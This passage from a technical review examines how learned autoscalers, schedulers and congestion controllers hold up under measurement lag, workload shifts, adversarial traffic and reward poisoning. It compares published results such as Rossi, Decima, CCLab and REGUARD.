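The threshold rule in the Rossi simulator adds containers when utilisation is high and removes them when it is low. When its utilisation readings were 10 seconds old, it kept adding containers after there were enough, then kept removing them after there were too few. The number of containers swung between the minimum and maximum, and demand repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

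Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running containers, has an autoscaler with protection against such swings. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its basic formula as

$$n_{\text{new}} = \left\lceil n \cdot \frac{u}{u^{*}} \right\rceil$$

where $n$ is the current number of copies, $u$ is the measured utilisation and $u^{*}$ is the target. Four copies at 80 percent utilisation with a target of 50 percent give 6.4, which the autoscaler rounds up to 7. By default, it runs every 15 seconds and ignores deviations of up to 10 percent. When reducing capacity, it uses the highest number it has recommended in the past five minutes, so a single outdated low reading can't remove copies.

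Khilji and colleagues built an equivalent controller and repeated the tests. Under the 10-second lag, the Rossi autoscaler's advantage fell from 965 cost units to 23. With lag, it did better than the Kubernetes-style rule in only three of eight combinations of target utilisation and scale-down window, by at most 62 units. The Kubernetes-style rule won when the target was 60 percent or higher.

The table also shows which controller loses more when conditions change. The learned autoscaler's difference from the Kubernetes-style rule moved from −31.6 under unchanged conditions to +23.0 under lag, so the rule lost about 55 units more than the autoscaler, despite the rule's protections. Under heavy tails, the autoscaler lost about 20 units more than either rule. This result is much smaller than the 965-unit advantage under lag, but it is more credible because it is similar against two quite different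 baselines.

A constant 10-second lag is also simpler than the delays in real systems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Autothrottle*, point out that when a service has too few processors, requests wait in queues, and missed latency targets show up only when those requests finish or time out. The delay therefore grows with the processor shortage, just as round-trip time measurements take longer to arrive when a network is more congested. A controller that copes with a constant lag may still fail when the lag grows in this way.

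### Results that reversed

Under lag, the Rossi autoscaler outperformed the simulator's threshold rule by 965 units when it kept learning during the test, but did 234 units worse than the rule when Khilji and colleagues froze its learning. Even without lag, freezing raised the autoscaler's cost from 204.1 to 608.9, so the reversal mostly reflects how much this autoscaler relies on continued learning. Neither AuTO's nor ACC's tests on changing traffic included a frozen copy for comparison.

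Changing the amount of lag reversed the ranking of Decima and static partitioning. With the lag parameter at 1.0, the upper limit of the simulator's calibrated range, Decima finished jobs 24 to 40 percent faster than static partitioning in all 30 runs. At 0.25, static partitioning was faster in 24 of 30 runs. Each lag setting used its own random delays, so these results don't form a smooth curve, but they show that a test at one setting can be misleading.

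Decima's heavy-tail result was also fragile. A few runs accounted for most of the average gain, and Decima performed better in only 16 of 30 runs. The adjusted p-value was 0.033 in a one-sided test in the observed direction, but about 0.066 in a two-sided test.

Decima's published 21 percent gain is hard to check because the released software doesn't include the real cluster or the strongest heuristic from its simulations. Khilji and colleagues used this software to train a Decima policy, which beat static partitioning by 3.0 percent. They also tested a scheduler that favours the job with the least remaining work, which they describe as stronger than static partitioning. Decima beat that scheduler in all four conditions.

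The second comparison is less reassuring than it sounds because, if the runs were the same, the supposedly stronger scheduler was a weaker baseline than static partitioning. Decima beat the new scheduler by about 1.8 million time units under lag and 410,000 under heavy tails, but beat static partitioning by only 716,396 and 8,044. Mao and colleagues had already found that a similar shortest-job-first rule builds up a backlog because it gives too many workers to one job. Their tuned heuristic would have been a better baseline.

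DeepRM's large advantage under lag came partly from how the experiment simulated delay. When an old decision was no longer possible, the scheduler did nothing, and this happened to Tetris* in 68.6 percent of the affected steps. When the scheduler instead started the first job that fit, DeepRM's advantage fell by about 63 percent, to roughly 72, which was still larger than its advantage without lag.

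The results for perturbed inputs are harder to explain. The perturbations changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70 percent of states and the Rossi autoscaler's action in 21 percent of steps, but overall performance barely changed, possibly because several actions are usually almost equally good. Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation by letting DeepRM choose among three jobs instead of ten, and the perturbations did no more harm than before.

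### What a single cost figure hides

In unchanged conditions, the Rossi autoscaler made about 1,500 reconfigurations per run, while the threshold rule made 56. This difference hardly affects the total cost because reconfigurations have a weight of only 0.01 in the cost function. When Khilji and colleagues raised the weight to 0.30, the threshold rule's advantage grew from 99 to 487 units, but the winner of each comparison stayed the same.

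Rossi's *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (2021) shows how strongly such weights shape a policy. When only response time counted, a learned autoscaler ran 6.6 copies on average and missed its target 1 percent of the time. When response time and resources had equal weight, it ran 3.6 copies and missed the target 39 percent of the time. The weights in ACC's reward have a similar effect, so separate figures for throughput, delay and losses are more informative than total reward.

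### Six algorithms on six loads

The 2026 benchmark described earlier, which moved a policy to five new loads, changes the load without adding delays or errors. Its researchers trained each algorithm on the wandering load for 50,000 decisions, using five random seeds. They then tested every policy on each load for 240 decisions, 15 seconds apart. Each decision could add or remove up to two copies of a program. The baseline was the Kubernetes formula with a target of 70 percent processor utilisation.

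The next table covers PPO, which the earlier example used, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which encourages varied actions during training. A violation is a step in which latency or the error rate exceeds its limit. The percentages show how much more each policy cost than the fixed rule on the same load.

| Load | Fixed rule: violations | PPO: violations | PPO: extra cost | SAC: violations | SAC: extra cost |
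|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering (training) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 13% | 1.9 | 28% |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 41% | 0 | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 36% | 0 | 60% |
| Steadily rising | 0 | 0 | 18% | 0 | 30% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 24% | 8.1 | 48% |
| Sudden surge | 15.0 | 19.1 | 43% | 18.9 | 86% |

Learning helped most on bursty load, where PPO had 54 percent fewer violations than the rule. On sudden surges, both learned policies had slightly more violations than the rule on average, but results varied so much between seeds that the difference may be due to chance. SAC's standard deviation on surges was 24.6, larger than its mean.

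The violation counts are useful only for comparison, because something is wrong with their scale: another algorithm, DDPG, has up to 989 violations in runs of 240 steps. DDPG did badly because it always settled on a single copy. The researchers blame a mismatch between its continuous outputs and the whole numbers of copies it had to choose. But SAC also produces continuous outputs and did well, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation. The mismatch is also less relevant to sending rates and marking thresholds, which can vary almost continuously.

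### The transfer tax

SAC had fewer violations than PPO on bursty load but used more resources. Depending on the load, it ran an average of 3.19 to 3.78 copies, compared with 2.68 to 3.18 for PPO and 2.0 to 3.0 for the fixed rule. The researchers call this trade-off a transfer tax, meaning that a policy uses more resources to perform well on new workloads.

The figures don't support the name's implication that the change of workload causes the extra cost. SAC already cost 28 percent more than the rule on its training load, and its cost fell by about 10 percent when it moved to bursty load. SAC seems to be a more cautious policy on every workload. On sudden surges, it cost 30 percent more than PPO and had almost the same number of violations.

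Measuring how much performance a policy loses when transferred to new loads would require training another policy on each one. The difference in performance between that policy and the transferred one would be an estimate of regret.

### Does a fixed rule avoid the tax?

A fixed rule can lose more or less than a learned policy when the workload changes, depending on the change. When the load changed from wandering to bursty, the calibrated rule's violations rose by 19.2, compared with 1.1 for PPO and 6.2 for SAC. Under the sudden surge, violations rose by 4.2 for the rule, 6.5 for PPO and 17.0 for SAC. These results give reason to doubt the researchers' argument that the rule has no transfer tax because it never trained on any workload.

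The rule's 70 percent target is also a choice that suits some loads better than others. In the benchmark's simulator, processor utilisation in percent is

$$u = 5 + 0.7\,\frac{Q}{n}$$

for $Q$ requests per minute and $n$ copies. At 70 percent, each copy handles about 93 requests per minute. At 50 percent, it handles about 64, so the rule would run roughly 44 percent more copies. On bursty load, this would put its cost between those of PPO and SAC, and the spare capacity would absorb part of each burst.

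A lower target would also speed up the rule's response. Simulated utilisation can't exceed 100 percent, so a rule with a 70 percent target can increase capacity by at most 43 percent per decision, before rounding, while one with a 50 percent target can double it. Running the rule at several targets would have shown whether PPO and SAC offer a better trade-off or just a more cautious one.

The benchmark's formula also leaves out Kubernetes' five-minute scale-down window, which spans 20 decisions. With the window, the rule would keep extra copies after one burst and have them ready for the next. It would cost more and probably have fewer violations, so PPO's advantage on bursty load might shrink. However, the simulator's utilisation formula may favour the rule, because the researchers chose it so that the rule would add capacity at about 100 requests per minute per copy.

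For other applications too, a good target depends on the workload. Wang and colleagues tried nine utilisation thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, for a Kubernetes-style autoscaler and chose the best one for each combination of application and load.

| Application | Daily cycle | Constant | Noisy | Bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train-Ticket | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hotel-Reservation | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
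| Social-Network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An operator who tuned Hotel-Reservation on constant load would choose a threshold of 0.7, which would be wrong when traffic became bursty. For Social-Network, the same threshold worked best on all four loads, so switching between them would require no retuning. The table doesn't show how much a wrong threshold reduces performance. The reduction may be small where neighbouring thresholds perform almost equally well.

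Fixed marking thresholds in switches also depend on the workload, but a rule with one adjustable number is much easier to recalibrate than a neural network. Wang and colleagues used one-hour workloads, so trying nine thresholds takes nine hours. At one decision every 15 seconds, training on a live system for the benchmark's budget of 50,000 decisions would take almost nine days.

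## Manipulated traffic and false measurements

The cluster experiments did not use workload changes chosen to do the most damage, and the small input errors aimed at DeepRM and the Rossi autoscaler barely changed their performance. An attacker may have more influence, because anyone whose traffic a controller measures can affect its decisions.

*(Self) Driving Under the Influence* (Meier, Holterbach and colleagues, 2019) compares manipulating traffic to mislead a network controller with telephone fraud in the 1960s. Callers got free long-distance calls by playing the tones that the telephone network used to control itself, until the phone companies moved those signals to a separate channel. Computer networks have mostly kept control separate too, since ordinary data packets don't change where a router sends traffic. Controllers that act on traffic measurements lose some of that protection,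 whether they are hand-written or trained.

### Who could mislead a controller

Meier and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access. Some control one or more servers and can change what those servers send. Others have access to a link, where they can delay, drop, alter or add packets but can't break encryption. The most powerful have an operator's access to the whole network, perhaps after tricking an employee. Meier and colleagues assume that every attacker knows the system's code and settings and lacks only secrets such as encryption keys.

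A cloud datacenter also has tenants, customers who rent machines and decide what those machines send, so they can manipulate traffic without breaking into anything. The table applies these kinds of access to the systems described earlier. Its last column is inferred from the systems' published designs, not from tested attacks.

| Who | Access | What they could distort |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Chooses what rented machines send, and when | The queues and marks that ACC measures, and the round-trip times that RL-CC measures |
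| Intruder on a server | The same, plus whatever the server reports | The lists of finished flows from which AuTO computes its rewards |
| Someone on a link | Can delay, drop or alter packets | Round-trip times and ECN marks |
| Operator-level insider | Switches, servers and central controllers | Any measurement, the reward weights or the policy itself |

An insider who can reconfigure the switches could do the most harm, but has little need to manipulate a policy. Tenants are a problem more specific to learned control, because their ordinary traffic is also training data.

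### Published attacks

Pytheas, a system for choosing video-streaming settings, groups similar viewers and learns from the quality they report. Meier and colleagues point out that false reports from some viewers could make Pytheas lower the video quality for the whole group. They also consider PCC, a congestion controller that tries slightly higher and lower sending rates and moves towards whichever works better. Someone on the network path could make both rates look equally good, so that PCC would keep varying its rate by up to 5 percent without settling. The effect on one flow is small, but many such flows to the same destination could cause large traffic fluctuations there.

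Handwritten systems can have this weakness too. Blink, for example, reroutes traffic when half of the flows it samples seem to be losing packets. In emulation, an attacker who controlled about 5 percent of the flows to a destination usually controlled half of the sampled flows within about 200 seconds, enough to trigger a false rerouting.

In *Good Learning, Bad Performance*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2022) attacked learned congestion controllers. An attacker can't see these controllers' inputs, so the researchers estimated them before disturbing them. The attack cut average throughput by about half, raised latency more than 36-fold, and raised the packet loss rate by 45 percent. Hidden inputs are evidently not enough protection. However, the figures don't show that learning caused the weakness, since a handwritten controller might have done as badly under the same attack.

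In RDMA networks, published attacks have targeted handwritten mechanisms and hardware. *LoRDMA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a denial-of-service attack on the combination of PFC and DCQCN that needs only a low average sending rate. *Harmonic* (Lou, Kong and colleagues, 2024) reports that a faulty or malicious tenant can harm other tenants' performance through resources inside the network card that existing isolation methods overlook. There appears to be no published attack on a learned datacenter controller, but this may only be because few outsiders have had access to one.

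### What a tenant could teach a switch

Yan and colleagues designed ACC for datacenters with many tenants, some of whom rent whole servers. They put the learning in the switches partly because operators of these datacenters can't easily change the network software on the servers. These operators also can't be sure that every server slows down when a switch marks its packets. The ACC experiments include no attacker, so the risks described here are inferences from the design.

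A tenant who shares a queue affects all three of the agent's traffic measurements (queue length, output rate and marked data) just by sending traffic. The measurements don't show whose packets are waiting, so the agent can't give one tenant's traffic less weight.

Misleading traffic could cause the agent to set a poor threshold for as long as the traffic lasted. If the agent learns online, the damage could last longer. When one tenant's machines ignore the marks, the queue stays long even at a low threshold, while senders that respond to the marks give up bandwidth. The agent would then train on data in which early marking does little good, and it might keep marking too late after that tenant had left.

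ACC's global memory could also pass this experience on to other switches. If 1,000 switches contribute equally, each supplies 0.1 percent of the memory, so accurate samples would ordinarily far outnumber one switch's misleading ones. But if no other switch has seen a particular mix of traffic, the misleading samples may be the only evidence about it. Yan and colleagues also say that online training prioritizes actions with large rewards, so a sample that makes a bad setting look good could have more influence than its share of the memory suggests.

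Cheng and colleagues' PET does not use the global memory, so it would keep such samples on the switch that collected them. GraphCC stops learning before deployment, so live traffic can't poison its training, but it can still mislead the agents while they run.

Researchers have studied poisoned training in other kinds of network control. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) examines attacks on the training of an agent meant to keep a network's critical servers running, and explores adversarial training as a countermeasure.

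### When poisoning is cheap

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, analyse an attacker who changes a learner's rewards to make it adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the attack costs

$$C=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|r_{h,t}-\hat r_{h,t}\right|$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ is the one the learner receives. They call a problem attackable if the learner can be made to follow the attacker's policy in nearly all episodes at a cost that grows more slowly than $T$.

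An attacker can steer the learner toward a chosen policy by changing rewards only slightly on average, because it has to act only when the learner deviates from that policy. Suppose setting A earns a reward of 0.8, setting B earns 0.4, and the attacker wants the learner to use B. Each time the learner tries A, the attacker lowers the reward by 0.5, to 0.3. If the learner tries A 1,000 times in a million steps, the reductions total 500, or an average of 0.0005 per step.

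This attack fails on some problems. The theory covers linear models, in which the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features. Suppose there is one feature, with a value of 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, and the true weight is 1. B's unaltered reward of 0.4 implies a weight of 1, and therefore a reward of 0.8 for A. No weight can make B look better than A without changing B's reward.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues turn this into a general test, which searches for weights that preserve the rewards of the attacker's policy and give that policy the largest possible margin over every other action. The problem is attackable if and only if this margin is positive. Otherwise, the amount of manipulation needed grows in proportion to $T$, even against a standard learner with no special defences.

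ACC only partly fits the theory. Its neural network is more flexible than a linear model, so accurate rewards for one setting may protect the estimates for another less well. But a tenant can't edit rewards inside a switch and would have to change them by sending real traffic, which costs money and also changes the queue. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues approximated standard reinforcement-learning tasks with linear models, and their test then predicted which tasks were vulnerable, but they give no guarantee for the original tasks.

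### CCLab: false round-trip times

CCLab lets researchers compare learned and handwritten congestion controllers under attack. For each controller, Chen and colleagues trained a separate reinforcement-learning agent as the adversary, using an emulated link with a 10 ms delay.

The learned controllers were Orca and Canopy. Orca runs the handwritten CUBIC algorithm, which adjusts the sending window with every acknowledgement, and a neural network periodically changes the window as well. Canopy builds on this approach and adds formal verification to the training. Both use the reward

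$$R=\frac{T-\lambda L}{B_{\max}}\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\gamma\,\mathrm{RTT}_{\min}}{\mathrm{RTT}}\right)$$

where $T$ is throughput, $L$ is the loss rate, $B_{\max}$ is the maximum bandwidth, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are constants. The lowest round-trip time, $\mathrm{RTT}_{\min}$, stands for the delay of an empty path. If the controller's value for it is too low, an empty path looks congested.

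In the first experiment, the adversary changed this value by up to 5 or 50 percent. Chen and colleagues treat this as a test of sensitivity, because a real attacker would need to interfere with the sender's own measurements.

The first adversary's reward was the negative of the controller's reward. This adversary raised the delay of Orca and Canopy, but for two handwritten controllers, BBR and TCP Vegas, it mainly reduced utilisation, and their queues also got shorter. These results are hard to compare because sending less normally shortens the queue. The improved adversary's reward was the negative of the utilisation, with a penalty whenever the queueing delay fell below the controller's normal level.

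| Controller | Normal utilisation | Errors up to 5% | Errors up to 50% | Loss at 50%, in percentage points | Normal queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | 94.3% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 2.6 | 19.2 ms |
| Orca | 81.4% | 80.5% | 73.7% | 7.7 | 4.3 ms |
| Vegas | 70.9% | 70.8% | 60.3% | 10.6 | 2.9 ms |
| BBR | 81.5% | 76.9% | 66.8% | 14.7 | 6.0 ms |

The learned controllers lost less, but learning is probably not the only reason. Canopy normally keeps 19 ms of data waiting at the link, compared with 3 ms for Vegas (last column), so the link can stay busy for longer when Canopy slows down by mistake. A datacenter operator with many short flows wouldn't want a standing queue, even if it made the controller more robust.

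The penalty also didn't work perfectly. Vegas's 95th-percentile queueing delay fell by almost a third under attack, so some of its loss was the ordinary tradeoff of lower throughput for lower delay. On traces from real cellular networks, the learned controllers again lost less, with Orca losing 4.3 points and Canopy 1.1. This time Vegas lost more than BBR, at 11.5 points against 7.0.

### CCLab: hostile bandwidth

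In the second experiment, the adversary left the measurements alone and varied the link's bandwidth between 1 and 96 Mbps. This is more realistic, because competing traffic can have a similar effect. With no other limits, the adversary jumped between the two extremes, which would defeat almost any controller. Chen and colleagues therefore limited the average change over a sliding window of $k$ steps:

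$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=t-k+1}^{t}\left|b_i-b_{i-1}\right|\le 48\ \text{Mbps}$$

where $b_i$ is the bandwidth at step $i$. The limit is still loose, since it lets the bandwidth alternate between 24 and 72 Mbps at every step.

For each controller, Chen and colleagues kept the trace that degraded its performance most, then ran all six controllers on all six traces. They measured losses relative to each controller's utilisation on random traces with the same limit. The last column, calculated from their results, gives each controller's gap to the best of the six on the same trace. All losses and gaps are in percentage points.

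| Controller | Utilisation on random traces | Loss on the trace built against it | Largest loss on any trace | Largest gap to the best controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy (learned) | 89.7% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Orca (learned) | 95.6% | 10.1 | 12.1 | 10.4 |
| Vegas | 65.2% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 42.5 |
| Illinois | 98.7% | 15.1 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| CUBIC | 94.5% | 7.7 | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| TCP LP | 85.6% | 10.2 | 29.6 | 34.2 |

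Chen and colleagues base their conclusion on the largest losses, which were 7 to 12 points for the learned controllers and 17 to 30 for the handwritten ones. The difference is much less clear when each controller is tested on the traces built against it, where CUBIC lost less than Orca and TCP LP lost about the same as Orca. For four of the six controllers, the most damaging trace came from an adversary trained against a different controller. The searches evidently missed the worst cases, so a better search might find larger losses for any of the six, including Orca and Canopy.

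A hostile trace may be hard for every controller, so a loss relative to random traces also isn't regret. *AdvNet* (Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring a trace by the gap between the tested controller and a reference under the same conditions. By the similar measure in the last column, Orca's worst result is about as bad as that of Illinois, a handwritten controller.

Orca's largest gap came on the trace built against it. On that trace, plain CUBIC reached 95.4 percent utilisation with 51 ms of queueing delay, while Orca reached 85.5 percent with 62 ms. Since Orca contains CUBIC, its neural network apparently reduced performance on this trace. The neural network seems to have helped on the trace built against Vegas, where Orca reached 90.9 percent utilisation and CUBIC reached 75.7 percent. Hè and colleagues report results less favourable to learned controllers, using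 REGUARD, their tool that searches for regret directly.

Handwritten controllers have serious hidden failures too. Ahmed and colleagues compared 17 Linux congestion controllers with one another in two sets of tests. In 448 of 544 comparisons, they found conditions in which the tested controller did worse than the reference controller. They also found a rare Linux bug that made TCP stop sending until a timer expired, and conditions in which version 1 of BBR had more than five times the throughput of version 3.

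### Why the learned controllers lost less

The learned controllers changed their windows less smoothly than the handwritten ones, contrary to what Chen and colleagues first suspected. On the trace built against Canopy, the average change in window size was 6,545 for Orca and 7,149 for Canopy, compared with 158 to 951 for the handwritten controllers. Chen and colleagues concluded that the learned controllers do better because they follow changes in bandwidth more quickly.

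TCP LP left capacity unused on the hostile trace because it responded slowly to changes in bandwidth. It is meant for background transfers that give way to other traffic, so it cuts its window when a smoothed measure of delay passes a threshold. Bandwidth on the trace repeatedly rose and fell, and each fall left some packets in the queue. After several cycles the delay passed the threshold, and TCP LP cut its window even though bandwidth might have recovered by then. It then grew the window so slowly that delay built up again before it could use the available capacity. Orca had 93 percent utilisation on the same trace.

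The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is mainly window measurements on one trace and a few plotted examples. An experiment that varied only how quickly a controller responds would be more convincing. The learned controllers also all combine a neural network with conventional TCP, so the results may not apply to a policy that sets rates by itself, as RL-CC's does. CCLab's 10 ms delay is thousands of times longer than a round trip in an RDMA datacenter, and the tests included no controller that relies on ECN marks, such as DCTCP or DCQCN.

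### Retraining Orca on hostile traces

Adversarial retraining adds conditions found by an adversary to a policy's training. Chen and colleagues continued training Orca on a mix of ordinary and hostile traces, choosing a hostile one 20 percent of the time. They did not change Orca's reward or neural network design.

| Test | Utilisation before | Utilisation after | Queueing delay before | Queueing delay after |
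|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile trace | 85.49% | 91.66% | 61.5 ms | 57.8 ms |
| Random traces | 95.58% | 94.65% | 12.7 ms | 12.9 ms |
| Ordinary simulated traces | 94.11% | 95.12% | 14.2 ms | 21.0 ms |
| Real cellular traces | 83.21% | 83.89% | 29.4 ms | 30.1 ms |

After retraining, Orca improved on the hostile trace and kept its utilisation elsewhere, but its queueing delay on ordinary simulated traces rose by 48 percent. The result was also very sensitive to the share of hostile traces used in training. With 10 percent hostile traces, utilisation fell to 80.1 percent on the hostile trace and 82.3 percent on random ones, so retraining made Orca worse on both. With 80 percent, Orca did well on the hostile trace but used only 33.7 percent of the bandwidth on random ones. Training on hostile traces alone reduced utilisation even on the hostile trace, to 57.2 percent.

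The CCLab paper also gives two different results for the chosen mixture on random traces, 94.65 percent and 90.82 percent, without explaining the difference. If the lower figure is right, retraining lowered the result on those traces by nearly 5 points instead of 1.

Chen and colleagues don't say whether they kept the hostile test trace out of the retraining, and they don't report testing the retrained policy against a new adversary trained to attack it. The gain therefore shows only that Orca can learn to handle a known kind of attack. An attacker who adapts to the new policy might still find another weakness.

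### When delay changes too

Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, judged learned controllers less favourably, without using an adversary. They compared three controllers trained by reinforcement learning (Orca, Sage and Astraea) and the online learner PCC Vivace against CUBIC and BBR version 3. In one test, repeated 50 times, a single flow ran for 300 seconds while the bandwidth and the delay of the empty path changed at random every 10 seconds.

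CUBIC made the best use of the available bandwidth, followed closely by BBR. All four learned controllers did much worse. Astraea achieved less than half the possible throughput, and Sage did worst. Orca's sending rate collapsed in one run when the path's delay rose sharply.

This is compatible with the CCLab results, because CCLab's hostile traces changed only the bandwidth. When the delay of an empty path rises from 20 to 200 ms, a controller that still uses the old minimum counts the extra 180 ms as queueing delay, although there is no queue. In Orca's reward, the ratio $\mathrm{RTT}_{\min}/\mathrm{RTT}$ falls to 0.1. By comparison, CCLab's false measurements were never wrong by more than half. Mazilu and colleagues also note that none of Orca, Sage and Astraea had been trained on changes in path delay, so retraining on hostile bandwidth traces would probably not fix the problem.

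The rates of the handwritten controllers, CUBIC and BBR, collapsed when Mazilu and colleagues held the path's delay constant and dropped up to 5 percent of packets at random. The learned controllers Orca, Sage and Astraea did slightly better in this test than in the one with changing delay. So which kind of controller looks more robust depends on which conditions the tester varies.

Test results also depend on what the tester measures. CCLab covers utilisation and delay, but not fairness. Mazilu and colleagues found that when two Orca flows with the same path delay shared a link whose buffer could hold one round trip's worth of data, one got more than twice the throughput of the other. In some tests with a small buffer, an Orca flow left competing CUBIC flows with almost no throughput. A tenant might care more about such an imbalance than about the link's total utilisation.

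Path delay is unlikely to change tenfold inside a datacenter, where distances are short and routes are similar, but round trips are so short that even small added delays matter. On ACC's testbed, someone on the path who added 6 microseconds to every round trip between racks would roughly double the round-trip time, even with no queue. RL-CC would probably respond by slowing the flow, unless it also updated its estimate of the empty network's delay.

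## REGUARD: finding avoidable failures and correcting them

CCLab's adversaries were designed to lower each controller's utilisation, but they often missed the controller's worst case. REGUARD, a tool from Princeton, instead searches for conditions with high regret, where a controller does much worse than another would. This steers the search away from conditions in which every controller fails. REGUARD then learns rules for correcting the policy from the behaviour of the controllers that did better.

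Hè and colleagues tested REGUARD on three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the bitrate of each chunk of a streamed video. Sage controls congestion on Internet paths and learned from recordings of handwritten congestion controllers. The third is a load balancer from Park, a platform for training learned controllers, and it assigns jobs to ten simulated servers of different speeds. None of the three manages a datacenter network, though load balancing is the closest to datacenter work.

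### A search on two levels

REGUARD tries to solve

$$\max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\Bigl[\,\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}J(\pi';e)-J(\pi;e)\Bigr]$$

where, as before, $J(\pi;e)$ is the learned policy's expected total reward in scenario $e$. The inner maximum picks the best controller for that scenario from a reference class $\Pi$. The outer maximum picks the scenario with the largest gap from the permitted set $\mathcal{E}$.

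REGUARD estimates the inner maximum by running several heuristics and taking the best result. For Sage, the heuristics are BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, an older form of TCP. Suppose that in some scenario Sage scores 0.30, BBR 0.80, CUBIC 0.25 and NewReno 0.20. The estimated regret is 0.50. If CUBIC were the only reference, Sage would seem to have no problem.

Each controller runs on its own copy of an emulated link, so one controller's packets can't fill another's queue. REGUARD applies every change in bandwidth, loss or delay to all the copies at the same moment and discards any step in which the copies get out of sync. A separate reinforcement-learning agent chooses the changes, and its reward is the performance gap between Sage and the best heuristic.

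The reference for Pensieve is given the bandwidth for the next few chunks, an advantage no real controller has, and tries every possible sequence of bitrates for them. Part of Pensieve's measured regret therefore comes from not knowing future bandwidth, and no correction could remove that part. Park's references are simple rules that send a job to the server that would finish it soonest, the one with the shortest queue, or the fastest one.

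The score also determines what counts as a failure. For Sage, each step earns

$$0.60\,\frac{\text{throughput}}{\text{capacity}}+0.25\,\frac{\text{base RTT}}{\text{RTT}}-0.15\,\text{loss}$$

with loss measured relative to capacity. A controller that fills the link but makes round trips four times as long scores 0.66 if it loses no packets. One that uses half the link and keeps the queue empty scores 0.55. An operator with many short flows might prefer the second controller, and for that operator REGUARD would be searching for the wrong failures.

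### Which conditions to permit

The operator defines the permitted set through constraints $c_1,\dots,c_m$:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{e : e \text{ satisfies } c_1,\dots,c_m\}$$

Hè and colleagues' example constraints include a loss rate of at most 0.01 percent, a maximum bandwidth, and limits on how quickly capacity changes and how jobs arrive. The search returns failures that will never happen if the constraints are too loose, and misses failures that will happen if they are too tight.

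Loose constraints can produce unrealistic scenarios, as they did for Pensieve. In the most extreme mismatch, the bandwidth was 0.001 Mbps, and Pensieve chose 4,300 Kbps where the reference chose 300. At that bandwidth, one second of video takes 72 minutes to download at Pensieve's bitrate and 5 minutes at the reference's, and no viewer would wait for either. But the score subtracts 4.3 points for every second of stalling, so the two scores differ by about 17,200 points per second of video, while the highest bitrate adds only 4.3 points.

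High regret therefore shows that a better result was possible, but that result may still have been poor. Setting a minimum bandwidth would have excluded this case.

### What the search guarantees

Hè and colleagues prove a bound on how far REGUARD's result can be from the true worst case. Let $R(e)$ be the regret against the best policy in $\Pi$, and $\hat R(e)$ the regret against the reference that REGUARD actually uses. The search returns scenario $\tilde e$, while the true worst case is $e^{*}$. Two errors separate them:

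- The search error $\varepsilon$ is the most by which $\hat R(\tilde e)$ can fall short of the largest possible $\hat R$.
- The reference error $\delta(e)$ is the most by which the reference can fall short of the best policy in $\Pi$ in scenario $e$.

The reference can't beat the best policy in $\Pi$, so the measured regret never overstates the true one:

$$R(\tilde e)\ \ge\ \hat R(\tilde e)$$

The search comes within $\varepsilon$ of the largest measured regret, which is at least as large as the measured regret at $e^{*}$:

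$$\hat R(\tilde e)\ \ge\ \hat R(e^{*})-\varepsilon$$

At $e^{*}$, the measured regret understates the true one by at most the reference error:

$$\hat R(e^{*})\ \ge\ R(e^{*})-\delta(e^{*})$$

Putting these together gives

$$R(\tilde e)\ \ge\ \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}}R(e)-\varepsilon-\delta(e^{*})$$

If the largest possible regret is 10, the search error is 1 and the reference error is 2, REGUARD finds a scenario with a regret of at least 7.

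An operator who finds a regret of 7 knows that the worst case is at least 7. That is useful for rejecting a policy, but approving one requires an upper limit. By the inequality, the worst case can't exceed $R(\tilde e)+\varepsilon+\delta(e^{*})$. Calculating this limit requires both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta(e^{*})$, and in practice nobody knows $\varepsilon$, because the search is itself a reinforcement-learning agent that may settle on a mediocre scenario. A regret of only 0.5 may therefore mean that the policy is robust or that the search was poor. Hè and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes a good search and doesn't prove that any particular algorithm provides one.

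The reference error has a similar problem. If $\Pi$ contains only BBR, CUBIC and NewReno, REGUARD can run all three, so the error is zero apart from measurement noise, but regret is then only the distance to the best of those three. An operator would want regret measured against every possible policy, and if $\Pi$ contains them all, the reference error is unknown. Adding heuristics brings the estimate closer to the best achievable performance, but the size of the remaining gap is still unknown.

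### What the search found

| Controller | Measure of the gap | REGUARD's scenarios | Best rival search | Normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | Video-quality score, as a base-10 logarithm | 4.84 | 4.00 (random search) | 1.09 |
| Sage | Combined score for throughput, delay and loss | 63.8% | 40.7% (random search) | 1.7% |
| Park | Completion time | 43.5% | 7.1% (Gilad and colleagues' method) | 0.3% |

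On the original scales, the average gap REGUARD found was 7.0 times that of the best rival for Pensieve, 1.6 times for Sage and 6.2 times for Park. The headline claim that the controllers lose 43 to 64 percent of achievable performance covers only Park and Sage, because Pensieve's gap isn't expressed as a percentage. Park's percentage probably measures something different from Sage's. It reached 203.8 percent, and a controller can't lose more than 100 percent of achievable performance, so it seems to be the extra time taken compared with the best heuristic. Taking 43.5 percent longer means working about 30 percent more slowly.

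Random search was the strongest baseline for two of the three controllers. The comparison uses averages, which puts random search at a disadvantage, because anyone using it to find a worst case would keep only the worst scenario.

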